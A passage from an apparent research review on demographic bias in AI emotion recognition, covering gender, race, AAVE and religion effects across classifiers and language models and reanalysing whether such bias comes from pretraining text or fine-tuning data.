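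*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent to the gender tests for newer models. The researchers used 1,000 captions describing a person in a photograph and the surroundings, and wrote each caption once about a man and once about a woman. Six models chose all the likely emotions from a list of 26. The models were GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, DeepSeek's chat model and two LLaMA models of very different sizes.

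Herbert and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that GPT-4o mini, Mistral and the larger LLaMA model have a gender bias for at least one emotion. Only four of their 155 significance tests have a p-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about eight. The four concern doubt, pleasure, anticipation and sensitivity. No model shows a significant difference for anger, fear, sadness or happiness.

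The models may still respond to gender in ways that this test misses. Like the demographic parity ratio, it compares only totals, so label changes in opposite directions cancel out. It also treats the two versions of a caption as unrelated, which makes small but consistent differences harder to detect.

Prompts meant to reduce bias didn't help. In one attempt, Herbert and colleagues showed Mistral two example captions that differed only in gender and had identical labels. The number of emotions with a significant gender difference rose from one to five.

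### Texts written by members of a group

A classifier can mislabel the emotions in a group's writing even if it treats sentences about that group fairly. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar, as in "She a nurse". They scored 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles County, posted between 2010 and 2014, by how many AAVE features each contained. Annotators then labelled the emotions in 875 of them. About half of these 875 tweets had many AAVE features, and only African American annotators who speak AAVE decided the labels for that half.

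SpanEmo, a popular classifier built on BERT, wrongly predicted anger for 25% of the non-angry tweets with few AAVE features and 60% of those with many. GPT-4o mini made fewer of these errors, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high for AAVE tweets as for the others. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE tweets.

Swearing may explain part of the problem. Some of the AAVE features involve swear words or a reclaimed slur, which speakers may use for emphasis or humour. Both the models' predictions and the labels of annotators who don't speak AAVE depended on these features more than AAVE speakers' labels did. This suggests that a model could learn the error from ordinary human labels.

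The exact error rates are less certain than the direction of the difference. Only three people labeled the AAVE-heavy tweets, with one or two per tweet. Dorn and colleagues also counted an emotion as present if SpanEmo scored it at just 0.05, which makes false alarms more likely. A stricter cutoff would lower both of SpanEmo's error rates and might change the gap between them.

Across neighbourhoods, predicted anger rose with the share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and fell with the share of white residents (−0.51). A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship. GPT-4o mini isn't included because its sample of 2,500 tweets was too small. Not all of the 2.7 million tweets were labelled, so the correlations could reflect prediction errors or real differences in mood, but the errors in the labelled sample would produce this pattern.

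The clearest evidence on gender comes from *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where authors tag posts with their own mood, to test whether word lists, trained classifiers and language models recognised each post as positive or negative. The word lists and trained classifiers confused positive and negative emotions significantly more often in men's posts in 43 of 45 comparisons, and significantly more often in women's posts in none. Nine openly available language models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, also made more errors for men.

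The gap was smallest for posts tagged "annoyed", "frustrated" or "angry" and largest for "excited", "furious" and "lonely". However, Smirnov and colleagues counted only errors of tone. Mistaking a man's fear for anger would not count as an error, because both emotions are negative. Their results therefore don't show whether classifiers predict anger too often for men.

Human readers also mislabel men's emotions more often than women's. In a separate set of 1,001 texts, their labels were wrong 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. Men may express their emotions less clearly, or readers may understand men less well.

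Human labels can also hide a bias. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares models' emotion ratings for videos of male and female speakers with people's ratings, and finds that gender bias varies widely between models. However, if the human raters exaggerated women's emotions, a model that matched them perfectly would exaggerate them too without appearing biased.

### Answers in the role of a group

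Gender differences are much larger when a model has to answer as a man or a woman. Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, took 7,586 descriptions of events from an international survey, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". They told GPT-4, a Mistral model and three sizes of Llama 2 to take the role of a man or a woman and name the main emotion they would feel. These are some of the totals for all five models:

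| Emotion | As a man | As a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |

Every model showed the same general pattern, but its strength varied. The largest Llama 2 model answered "anger" 3,270 times as a man and 645 times as a woman, while Mistral had the smallest differences overall.

These answers fit the stereotype of angry men and sad women far better than the EEC results, where BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet predicted higher anger intensity for women. The instructions may be one reason. One version described staying true to the "characteristics and attributes of this role" as critical. A model given just the event and the gender can do that only by using some idea of how men and women differ.

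Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues argue that the answers reflect stereotypes, not real experience. To test this, they compared a mid-sized Llama 2 model's answers with the emotions people reported in the survey. When answering as a man, the model identified 93% of the angry events, but only 51% of its "anger" answers were right. When answering as a woman, it identified 49% of the angry events, and 81% of its "anger" answers were right. The model therefore overused anger in the male role. But the survey asked people to describe situations for all seven of its emotions, so it doesn't measure how often men and women get angry.

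Roles based on religion gave less consistent results. *Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry et al., 2024) tested seven models on the same events in 19 roles, such as "devout Muslim", "cultural Jew" and a non-religious person. The Llama 2 models often answered with fear, shame or gratitude in Muslim roles and with shame in Jewish roles. GPT-4o's answers differed little between religions, except in Buddhist roles, where all the models often answered with compassion.

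The fear that Llama 2 attributed to Muslims resembles the surplus of fear labels that BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 gave to sentences about Muslims. But any fear in the role test is the Muslim's own, while a classifier's fear label doesn't specify who is afraid. Llama 2 also often attributed fear to devout Christians.

One Llama 2 model refused to answer 56% of the time when asked to respond as a Jew and 32% as a Muslim, compared with 6% as a Catholic. Its remaining answers may be unrepresentative if it refused mainly for certain events. Llama 3 refused far less often, and GPT-4o never refused.

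A larger model also linked Black roles with anger. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 405B short scenarios, each written by GPT-4o to suggest one of 135 emotions without naming it. The model completed sentences such as "As a woman, I think the emotion involved in this situation is". In the role of a Black person, it often mislabeled sadness as anger. As a low-income woman, it often mislabeled other emotions as fear. As a physically disabled person, it answered "frustration" for 26.5% of all scenarios.

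Okawa and colleagues also gave scenarios to 60 people and found some of the same errors. Black participants were more likely to interpret fear as anger, and women to interpret anger as fear. The model may therefore have reproduced real differences in how people read these situations. The comparison is tentative because only 16 participants were Black, and a scenario may have reasonable answers other than GPT-4o's intended emotion.

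In the newest study, *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano react to 600 news headlines while playing roles such as a 25-year-old Black man. The models rated their reactions on six scales, such as calm to angry. Of 84 significant differences between Black and white roles, 82 showed more negative reactions for the Black role. The pattern remained when the headlines had nothing to do with race, and when the prompt stated whether a headline was true.

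This is strong evidence that recent models still associate race with negative emotions, though the total of 82 covers fear, confidence and other scales as well as anger. AlDahoul and colleagues tested only small, inexpensive models, so larger ones may behave differently.

According to *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026), models' accuracy at recognising emotions stayed fairly stable when they played people of different nationalities. They generally recognised joy and fear well but often confused shame, guilt and disgust with sadness.

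### When a model knows who the user is

Many chatbots now store facts about their users, so a model may have information about a person's background without having to play a role. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with and without a user profile. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the right answer is that he feels joy. The profile describes the user, not Kevin, so it shouldn't affect the answer.

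It did in 11 of the 15 models, and most of them became less accurate. Six models did significantly worse with a profile of a disadvantaged user than with one of an advantaged user, while one did better. This table gives the accuracy in percent for three of the six:

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
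| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |

For Claude and Llama, adding any profile lowered scores far more than changing the user's social position did. The drop seems to come from the irrelevant information itself, whoever it describes. The test has only 33 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's five-point gap amounts to fewer than two questions per profile.

The effects of religion, gender and age differed between models. DeepSeek-R1 did better with Christian users than with Muslim ones, while Qwen3 4B did well with Muslim users. These scores measure only how often a model is right, not whether it assigns more anger or fear to a particular group.

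### Where the results agree on anger

Anger is the easiest emotion to compare. This table shows which group had more of it in each study:

| Study | Material | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadan and colleagues | Sentences about a group | African Americans in GPT-2 and T5, European Americans in XLNet | Women in three models, men in T5 (EEC) |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Sentences about a group | African Americans in 28 of 46 systems | Women in 21 systems, men in 13 |
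| Herbert and colleagues | Captions about a person | Not tested | No significant difference |
| Dorn and colleagues | Tweets by a group | Writers of AAVE | Not tested |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Events, answered in a role | Not tested | Men |
| Okawa and colleagues | Scenarios, answered in a role | Black people | Men |

Every study that tested race found more anger predicted for African Americans, across very different models and tasks, although XLNet and BERT are exceptions. The causes may differ. A model may react to swear words in a tweet, to a first name in a template, or to an instruction to imagine a Black person's feelings. An association in the pretraining text could contribute to all three, but a model could also learn to connect swearing with anger from labelled examples.

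The direction of the gender difference depends on the task. Most systems given text about men or women assigned more anger to women or showed no difference, while models asked to take the role of a man or a woman assigned more anger to men. The role tests are therefore poor evidence of how a classifier will treat a sentence about a man or a woman.

### What a wrong label can do

False anger labels could keep people from getting jobs. Suppose an employer used SpanEmo to screen written answers from 200 applicants, none of them angry, half of whom write in AAVE. At its error rates for tweets, SpanEmo would label 60 of the AAVE writers and 25 of the others as angry. If the employer rejected all 85, those applicants would have no way of knowing why. The real gap might be smaller, because people write more formally in job applications than on Twitter.

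A clinic might use emotion detection to sort patients' messages. A false anger label could make a patient who is joking or in pain seem hostile before a doctor reads the message. Dorn and colleagues cite earlier research that links misjudged emotions to fewer opportunities at work and poor communication with health-care providers. They warn that emotion classifiers could make both problems worse, although they didn't study any employer or clinic that uses one.

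Failing to detect emotions can also cause harm. An app that offers support to users who seem distressed will reach fewer of the men who need it. Researchers who compare groups can also mistake a classifier's errors for a real difference. If 30% of women's posts and 30% of men's posts express loneliness, but a classifier detects 70% of the lonely posts by women and only 60% of those by men, then 21% of women's posts and 18% of men's will appear lonely. Loneliness would look about 17% more common among women. Smirnov and colleagues calculated that false differences of this kind could exceed 10% for almost half of the combinations of model and mood they tested, and reach 50% in the worst cases. For comparison, they cite a 40% rise in sadness on social media in the United States after the basketball player Kobe Bryant died.

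## Do the predictions lean the same way as the text?

The predictions sometimes lean the same way as the pretraining text. GPT-2's pretraining text mentions fear more often alongside Muslims than alongside Christians or Jews, and the classifier built on GPT-2 also predicts fear with more confidence for Muslims. But across all groups and emotions, the predictions match the direction of the pretraining text only about half the time. They match more often where a classifier has a clear gap between two groups, although the tweets used for fine-tuning match those gaps almost as well.

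### The case for bias transfer

Kadan gives the basic reasoning in the thesis. Developers build many applications on networks that were pretrained on large datasets, so biases in those datasets can end up in the applications. Kadan and colleagues support this with examples in which the text and the predictions have the same imbalance:

| Example | In the pretraining text | In the predictions |
|---|---|---|
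| GPT-2: more fear for Muslims | 36.00%, against 28.39% for Jewish and 16.66% for Christian terms | Higher than for Christians or Jews, both p-values below 10⁻¹² |
| GPT-2: more anger for African Americans | 16.53%, against 15.05% for European American terms | Higher on all three test sets, all significant |
| BERT: more joy for Christians | 51.94% in WikiEn and 51.12% in BookCorpus, the highest of the three religions | Higher than for Muslims (p = 0.033), no clear difference from Jews |
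| BERT: more joy for European Americans | Ahead by 0.15 points in WikiEn and 2.94 in BookCorpus | Higher on the EEC and CSP |
| BERT: more anger for women than men | Ahead by 1.29 points in WikiEn, behind by 1.46 in BookCorpus | Higher on all three test sets, all significant |
| GPT-2: more fear for women and non-binary people than for men | 21.80% and 23.02%, against 19.56% for male terms | No significant difference in this direction |

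The GPT-2 result for Muslims is the best of these examples because the gap is large in the text and consistent in the predictions. The results don't support the last example, since GPT-2's only significant gender difference in fear is on the EEC, where the intensity is very slightly higher for men.

Religion has the largest imbalance in the pretraining text, and Kadan and colleagues also find the most bias for religion in all four models. They believe the imbalance could explain the bias. They have the same concern about newer models trained on similar sources, such as Google's PaLM and LaMDA, and about Flan-T5, a variant of T5.

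This is a reasonable hypothesis, but Kadan and colleagues go further and say their results "demonstrated" that the biased predictions follow patterns in the text. They didn't formally test the link, and they don't list the cases where the text and the predictions disagree. With so many combinations of model, emotion and group, some predictions would match the text even if it had no influence on them.

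### Counting every comparison

The published tables are enough for a simple test. The counts below are new calculations from those tables, not results reported by Kadan and colleagues.

Each comparison takes one model, one emotion and two groups. It is a match if the group with the higher co-occurrence share in the text also has the higher intensity in the predictions, as shown by the sign of the Average Confidence Score (ACS).

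The scores for men and women, for race and for religion come from CSP. Those for non-binary people come from BITS, the only test set that includes them. BERT and XLNet were both pretrained on Wikipedia and BooksCorpus, so their comparisons count only if the same group ranks higher in both WikiEn and BookCorpus.

T5's predictions lean the same way as the text in C4-Val for anger, but not for joy. Anger has a share of 7.71% for African American terms and 7.06% for European American ones, and T5's ACS for anger is 0.070, which means higher intensity for African Americans. Joy also has a slightly higher share for African American terms (63.95% to 63.49%), but T5's ACS for joy is −0.078, which means higher intensity for European Americans.

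There are seven pairs of groups and four emotions, or 28 comparisons per model. BERT and XLNet lose ten each because WikiEn and BookCorpus disagree or, in one case, because WikiEn has a tie. That leaves 92:

| Model | Matches, all comparisons | Matches where p is below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16 of 28 | 9 of 10 |
| T5 | 16 of 28 | 8 of 11 |
| BERT | 11 of 18 | 7 of 10 |
| XLNet | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 |
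| All | 49 of 92 (53%) | 27 of 37 (73%) |

The choice of test set makes little difference. When the EEC replaces CSP for race and for men and women, 49 of 92 comparisons still match, as do 31 of the 44 significant ones.

### Why the two totals differ

The 53% and the 73% measure different things. The total for all comparisons measures how often the predictions lean the same way as the text. Many of the scores are so close to zero that their sign is almost random. For example, GPT-2's ACS for fear between men and non-binary people is 0.0004. Such scores pull the total towards 50% even if the text has a real effect in other comparisons.

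Looking only at significant results removes most of this noise, but it also removes cases that count against bias transfer, where the text has a large gap and the predictions have none. In WebText-250, for example, joy's share is 20 points higher for Christian terms than for Jewish ones, yet GPT-2's joy intensities for the two groups are practically the same (p = 0.944). The 73% therefore shows only that when a classifier has a consistent gap, that gap usually runs in the same direction as the one in the text.

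If every comparison were like an independent coin toss, 27 or more matches out of 37 would have a probability of less than 1%. That figure would be misleading, because the comparisons depend on each other in several ways:

- An emotion's share can only rise if another falls, so a high fear share for Muslim terms also affects their shares for joy, anger and sadness.
- The comparisons of men with non-binary people and of women with non-binary people use the same non-binary sentences. Their scores have the same sign in 14 of 16 cases.
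- BERT and XLNet share the same two counted sources, and all four models share the same tweets and test sentences.

The built-in error in ACS also changes how many matches to expect by chance, because it favours the group that Kadan and colleagues put first, such as men or Christians. In the 92 comparisons, that group is ahead in 62 of the scores but in only 37 of the text gaps. If each model's positive and negative scores were shuffled at random among its comparisons, we would expect about 43 matches, not 46 (half). For the significant comparisons, we would expect about 19 of 37. Both observed totals are higher, which is modest support for a link, but there's no simple way to say how unlikely they would be by chance.

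### Larger gaps in the text don't give more matches

If the text shaped the predictions, the agreement should be best where the text has the largest gaps. A small gap could easily disappear in fine-tuning or come from a counting error, while a gap of 20 points should be harder to lose. Sorting the comparisons by group gives a different picture:

| Groups | Matches, all comparisons | Matches where p is below 0.05 |
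|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 5 of 10 | No significant results |
| Non-binary people and men or women | 15 of 28 | 10 of 14 |
| Race | 10 of 14 | 8 of 9 |
| Religion | 19 of 40 | 9 of 14 |

Race has the smallest gaps in the text and the most agreement, but some of the matches depend on very small differences. BERT and XLNet both predict more intense sadness for African Americans, which counts as a match because sadness has a higher share for African American terms in both sources. In WikiEn, the two shares are 29.38% and 29.37%, and a difference that small is unlikely to have affected either model.

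Religion has by far the largest gaps, and slightly fewer than half of its comparisons match. Of all 92 comparisons, 21 have a gap of at least five points in the text (in both sources, for BERT and XLNet). Only 9 of those 21 match, compared with 40 of the other 71.

The religion results come from only 104 sentences per group, and the intensity measures probably use even fewer, so some scores may have the wrong sign by chance. Of the 21 results, six are significant, and four of those lean the same way as the text. But six results are too few to show that large gaps in the text carry over reliably.

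The matches for non-binary people are weak evidence for another reason: the word counts did not include "non-binary" and "queer", which the test sentences use. Without the non-binary comparisons, 34 of 64 match, including 17 of the 23 significant ones. The percentages hardly change, but XLNet no longer looks much worse than BERT, because it matched none of its six non-binary comparisons. On the rest, XLNet matches 6 out of 12 and BERT matches 7.

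WikiEn and BookCorpus make up only about 12% of XLNet's pretraining text, so XLNet should arguably match them least well even if bias transfer is real. Its low total is therefore poor evidence against bias transfer.

### Swapping the text of GPT-2 and T5

A better control is to compare each model's predictions with text it wasn't trained on. If GPT-2's predictions reflect WebText and T5's reflect C4, each model should match its own training text better than it matches the other's.

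| Predictions | Compared with WebText-250 | Compared with C4-Val |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, all comparisons | 16 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| T5, all comparisons | 19 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| GPT-2, p below 0.05 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| T5, p below 0.05 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 11 |

The predictions of GPT-2 and T5 lean the same way as their own pretraining text in 32 of 56 cases, and the total is the same when each model is compared with the other's text. Among the significant results, the total is 17 of 21 in both comparisons. GPT-2 matches its own text slightly better than T5's, but T5 also matches GPT-2's text better than its own.

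This doesn't rule out an effect of pretraining. WebText and C4 both consist of web pages, and the same group is ahead in both corpora in 19 of the 28 comparisons, so only the other nine can distinguish the two sources. If most web text links Muslims with fear, both models could have learned that link from their own training data. But GPT-2's agreement with WebText isn't evidence that WebText in particular caused its predictions, because the T5 classifier, which wasn't trained on WebText, agrees with it at least as well.

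### Where the text and the predictions disagree

Among the three religions, anger has its highest share for Jewish terms in all four pretraining texts. This is one of the most consistent patterns in the word counts, so we would expect it to appear in the predictions if any pattern did. Only T5 predicts the highest anger intensity for Jews, and only the difference from Muslims is significant. BERT and XLNet predict the highest anger intensity for Muslims, and GPT-2 has no significant religious difference in anger.

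The fear results are also less consistent than the GPT-2 example suggests. In C4-Val, fear's share is 23.09% for Muslim terms and 9.33% for Christian ones, but T5 predicts about the same fear intensity for both groups. XLNet shows no significant difference either, and in both models the intensity is slightly higher for Christians. The predicted labels do match the text, since both classifiers predicted fear for more Muslim than Christian sentences.

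T5's fear predictions for Jews contradict the text most clearly. Fear is about twice as common for Jewish terms as for Christian terms in C4-Val (19.70% to 9.33%), but T5 predicts fear with significantly less confidence for Jews than for Christians (p = 0.001) and gives the label to slightly fewer Jewish sentences. Too little data or random variation alone do not easily explain this.

Joy is a useful test of whether T5's gender differences follow C4-Val, where joy has a higher share for women, or the tweets, where it has a higher share for men. T5 predicts higher joy intensity for men on all three test sets, and the difference is significant on the EEC and BITS. The gaps are tiny, at most 0.009 in the two significant cases, but they match the direction in the tweets.

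A prediction can fail to match the word counts even when no association was lost from the text. The Jewish word list, for example, includes "auschwitz" and "likud", and most of the test sentences are unlikely to contain such words. T5 may have learned nothing frightening about the word "Jewish" itself, in which case its low fear intensity would agree with the relevant part of the text. But if the counts are too crude for the mismatches to matter, the matches are no more informative.

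### Labels give another answer

ACS covers only intensities. For religion, the label counts inferred from the demographic parity ratios also show which group received each emotion more often. Applying the same rule to them gives 23 matches out of 37, after leaving out three ties. This is better than the 19 of 40 for intensities. BERT has the best record on both measures, but GPT-2 and XLNet change places:

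| Model | Matches by intensity | Matches by label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5 of 8 | 7 of 7 |
| XLNet | 3 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| T5 | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| GPT-2 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

BERT's labels match the text in every comparison that isn't a tie. It predicted anger and fear for more Muslim and Jewish sentences than Christian ones, and joy for more Christian sentences, as expected from the word counts. This is the strongest evidence for bias transfer in the tables, and Kadan and colleagues don't mention it. However, some of the differences are only two sentences, and the seven comparisons aren't independent.

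Of the four models, GPT-2 matches its text best on significant intensities and worst on labels. The largest gap in its text, WebText-250, is in joy, which has a share of 47.54% for Christian terms and 25.06% for Muslim terms. But GPT-2 predicted joy for more Muslim than Christian sentences (11 to 6). It also predicted anger for more Christian than Muslim sentences (15 to 9), although anger has a higher share for Muslim terms in the text.

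Whether a model appears to follow its text depends partly on the measure. GPT-2 is the best example of bias transfer if only significant intensities are considered, but if only labels are considered, the best example is BERT, and GPT-2 could be cited as evidence against bias transfer.

### Does religion have more bias because the text does?

Kadan and colleagues' argument from the size of the gaps depends on a fair comparison between religion and race. They tested religion only on CSP, so race should also be measured on CSP. This table compares the average gap between groups in the text, in percentage points, with the average of the mean intensity differences in the predictions. For BERT and XLNet, the text figure is the average for WikiEn and BookCorpus.

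| Model | Text: religion | Text: race | Text: men and women | Predictions: religion | Predictions: race | Predictions: men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.071 |
| GPT-2 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| XLNet | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| T5 | 8.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.075 |

The religious gaps in the text are roughly 7 to 15 times as large as the racial gaps, but in the predictions they are only 2% to 15% larger. The gender gaps are larger than the racial gaps in the text but smaller in the predictions of all four models.

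If the gaps in the predictions depended mainly on the pretraining text, they should have been much smaller for race than for religion. Something else must produce most of the racial differences, and it could produce much of the religious ones too. Ordinary instability in the predictions is one possible cause, since it also raises the mean intensity difference. Unusual wording could also contribute. Writers often mention that someone is Black but rarely that someone is white, so a sentence that specifies "white" may be unlike most of a model's pretraining text, whatever emotions appear near the word.

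The labels support Kadan and colleagues better. On CSP, the demographic parity ratio is below 0.80, the threshold for bias, in 21 of 48 results for religion (44%), compared with 3 of 16 for race (19%) and 2 of 16 for men and women. However, religion can fall below this threshold more easily because it has fewer sentences. If a classifier predicts joy for about 10% of the sentences about the group with the higher rate, that is roughly 10 of 104 sentences for religion, and a difference of three counts as bias. For race, it is roughly 57 of 566, and the difference would have to be at least 12.

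The comparison between religion and race is also imperfect because the sentences differ. The crowd workers' sentences about religion may describe more emotional events than those about race, or leave more room for the prediction to change. A cleaner test would put religious and racial terms into the same sentences.

### The tweets fit about as well

Every classifier learned its labels from the same SemEval-2018 tweets, so the tweets are an obvious alternative source of bias. The same count with the emotion shares in the tweets, again using the scores on CSP, gives these results:

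| Groups | Matches with the tweets |
|---|---|
| Race | 13 of 16 |
| Religion | 23 of 48 |
| Men and women | 4 of 16 |

The fine-tuning tweets link African American terms with anger and sadness, and European American terms with fear and joy. All 11 significant racial differences in the models' predictions on CSP match this pattern. The racial gaps are also much larger in the tweets than in the pretraining text, so fine-tuning is a more natural explanation for these differences than pretraining.

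But the 13 matches are much weaker evidence than 13 independent matches would be. All four models are compared with the same tweets, so there are only four directions to match, one for each emotion. If the models have similar racial differences for another reason, such as greater familiarity with European American names, a chance match with the tweets is counted four times. The racial shares also come from very few tweets.

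For men and women, the predictions mostly don't lean the same way as the fine-tuning tweets. The tweets contain many more gender terms than racial ones, and link women with anger, fear and sadness and men with joy. The predictions agree in only 4 of 16 comparisons, and in only one of the four that are significant. This suggests that the classifiers don't simply reproduce the imbalances that word counts find in their fine-tuning data. The models were trained on the tweets last, and for 100 passes. If word counts in the tweets can't predict the direction of a gap, it would be surprising if word counts in the pretraining text could.

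The two sources can also be compared directly. Leaving out the non-binary comparisons, for which the tweets have no counts, there are 64 in which both the pretraining text and the tweets have a group ahead:

| Direction in the two sources | All comparisons | p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, and the predictions agree | 19 of 36 | 11 of 13 |
| Opposite directions, and the predictions agree with the pretraining text | 15 of 28 | 6 of 10 |
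| Opposite directions, and the predictions agree with the tweets | 13 of 28 | 4 of 10 |

Among the significant results, most of the predictions that lean the same way as the pretraining text are in comparisons where the tweets lean that way too. These include GPT-2's predictions of fear for Muslims and anger for African Americans, two of Kadan and colleagues' main examples. Where the pretraining text and the tweets lean different ways, the predictions are split almost evenly between them. Fifteen of those 28 comparisons involve Jewish terms, whose shares in the tweets may be based on only four matches. Without those 15, six predictions lean the same way as the pretraining text and seven the same way as the tweets.

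These figures don't prove that the tweets caused the bias, because pretraining could have linked a group to an emotion and fine-tuning could have strengthened that link. GPT-2 has a large Muslim–Christian difference in fear intensity and XLNet has none. Both learned from the same tweets, so differences between them must come from their pretraining, their design or the way Kadan and colleagues trained them.

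Labelled data may also affect a classifier in ways the word counts don't capture. *Uncovering Political Bias in Emotion Inference Models* (2024) argues that annotators' political views can influence a model's predictions through the labels they assign. If annotators read anger into tweets about a group they dislike, a classifier could learn to do the same even if angry words were no more common in those tweets. Kiritchenko and Mohammad write that bias in an emotion system can come from its learning method, its labelled data, any additional language resources, or a combination of these.

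Kadan and colleagues' tables don't show whether an imbalance in the predictions comes from the pretraining text or the tweets, because each model has only one version, trained on one set of pretraining text and one set of tweets. To separate the two sources, researchers would have to change one, keep the other fixed and see whether the predictions change.

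## Do other studies link model bias to counts in pretraining text?

Other researchers have found that a language model's biases correlate with word associations in its own pretraining text. They studied stereotypes or sentiment, not anger, fear, joy and sadness, so their results are stronger evidence for bias transfer in general than for the transfer of emotion bias.

Most of these researchers compared a model with its pretraining text across dozens or thousands of words or sentences. That is a stronger test than checking the direction of 92 gaps in BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, but the correlations can still have several explanations.

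### Stereotypes in OLMo 2 and Pythia

The largest and newest of these studies, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested more than 780 saved copies of language models from different points in training. It compared two of the models, OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, with samples of their pretraining text. Both models have about a billion parameters, and their developers have released the pretraining text and the saved copies.

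The test sentences come in pairs, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". They are from StereoSet, a collection of stereotypes, and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, after adjusting for sentence length.

For each pair, Yahia and colleagues counted how often the group word had each of the other two words within 40 words on either side. "Lazy" might appear near "Italy" more often than "diligent" just because it is a more common word. They therefore used pointwise mutual information, which takes the overall frequency of each word into account. The difference between the two values for a pair comes down to:

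Difference = log₂ [(*lazy* near *Italy* ÷ all *lazy*) ÷ (*diligent* near *Italy* ÷ all *diligent*)]

Suppose "lazy" appears 20,000 times in the text, 320 of them near "Italy", and "diligent" appears 5,000 times, 40 of them near "Italy". The two shares are 1.6% and 0.8%, so the difference is log₂ 2 = 1. A positive value means that the text favours the stereotype. (The full formula also adds 1 to every count, to avoid dividing by zero.)

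Unlike the word-list totals of Kadan and colleagues, this method uses the exact words of each test pair.

Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more often in pairs where the pretraining text favoured it more strongly, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no positive correlation before training, but a significant one from step 2,000 onward in both models and on both sets of sentences. At the end of pretraining, the correlation was clearly positive for most types of stereotype in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, so no single type accounts for the overall result.

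Their explanation is that stereotypes are frequent word patterns, which a model learns the same way it learns the rest of the language. As evidence, they point out that the correlation rose as the models got better at predicting the last word of a passage. OLMo 2 1B acquired most of its bias in the first 7% of pretraining.

The timing is weak evidence, because a model can't be biased toward "lazy" over "diligent" before it has learned what either word goes with. The correlation is better evidence, but it doesn't show which sentences the model learned from. People who believe a stereotype express it in many ways, and a model could learn it from jokes about long lunches that never use the word "lazy". The count would then indicate that the stereotype is in the text without being the cause of the bias.

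The bias scores themselves are also hard to interpret. These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, in percent:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Before training | After pretraining | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,677 | 46.1 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Gender | 320 | 56.9 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Race | 508 | 52.6 | 59.5 | 56.3 |
| Religion | 111 | 20.7 | 43.2 | 44.1 |

A score of 50% should mean no preference, but the untrained model chose the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religious pairs. Something about the sentences, such as their length or spelling, must favour the other version. The score for religion more than doubled during pretraining but stayed below 50%, which would normally count as a preference against stereotypes. On StereoSet, however, ten smaller Pythia models averaged 64% for religion, so whether a model appears to have a religious bias can depend on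 the test sentences.

Those ten Pythia models were trained on the same text, but each with different random starting parameters and the text in a different order. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, and their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Some of the differences between BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 could also be due to chance, since Kadan and colleagues tested only one pretrained version of each. Across 25 larger models trained on different mixtures of text, the overall score varied by about 8 points, so the choice of text may matter more than the random start.

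### Later training can reverse a bias

Bias transfer also requires the association to survive later training. Yahia and colleagues tested this in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 by comparing each pretrained model with the assistant built from it. They disrupted the assistant's representation of the group word, which weakened its preference for the stereotype, then restored internal values one at a time. Values copied from the pretrained model restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own values did. The assistants had apparently kept the stereotype representations formed in pretraining.

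Research on occupations has found different results. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same family. They used the search tool by Elazar and colleagues to retrieve up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations, then counted the sentences that mentioned the occupation along with a male or female term. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male terms. The researchers then had the pretrained model and two assistants based on it continue or answer prompts about each occupation, collecting more than 3 million responses.

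The pretrained model's responses closely matched its pretraining text but slightly exaggerated the imbalance. For computing and mathematical occupations, women's share was 5.7 percentage points lower in its responses than in the text. In the two assistants' responses, that share was 18 and 47 points higher than in the text, and the overall correlation with the text was only moderate to low.

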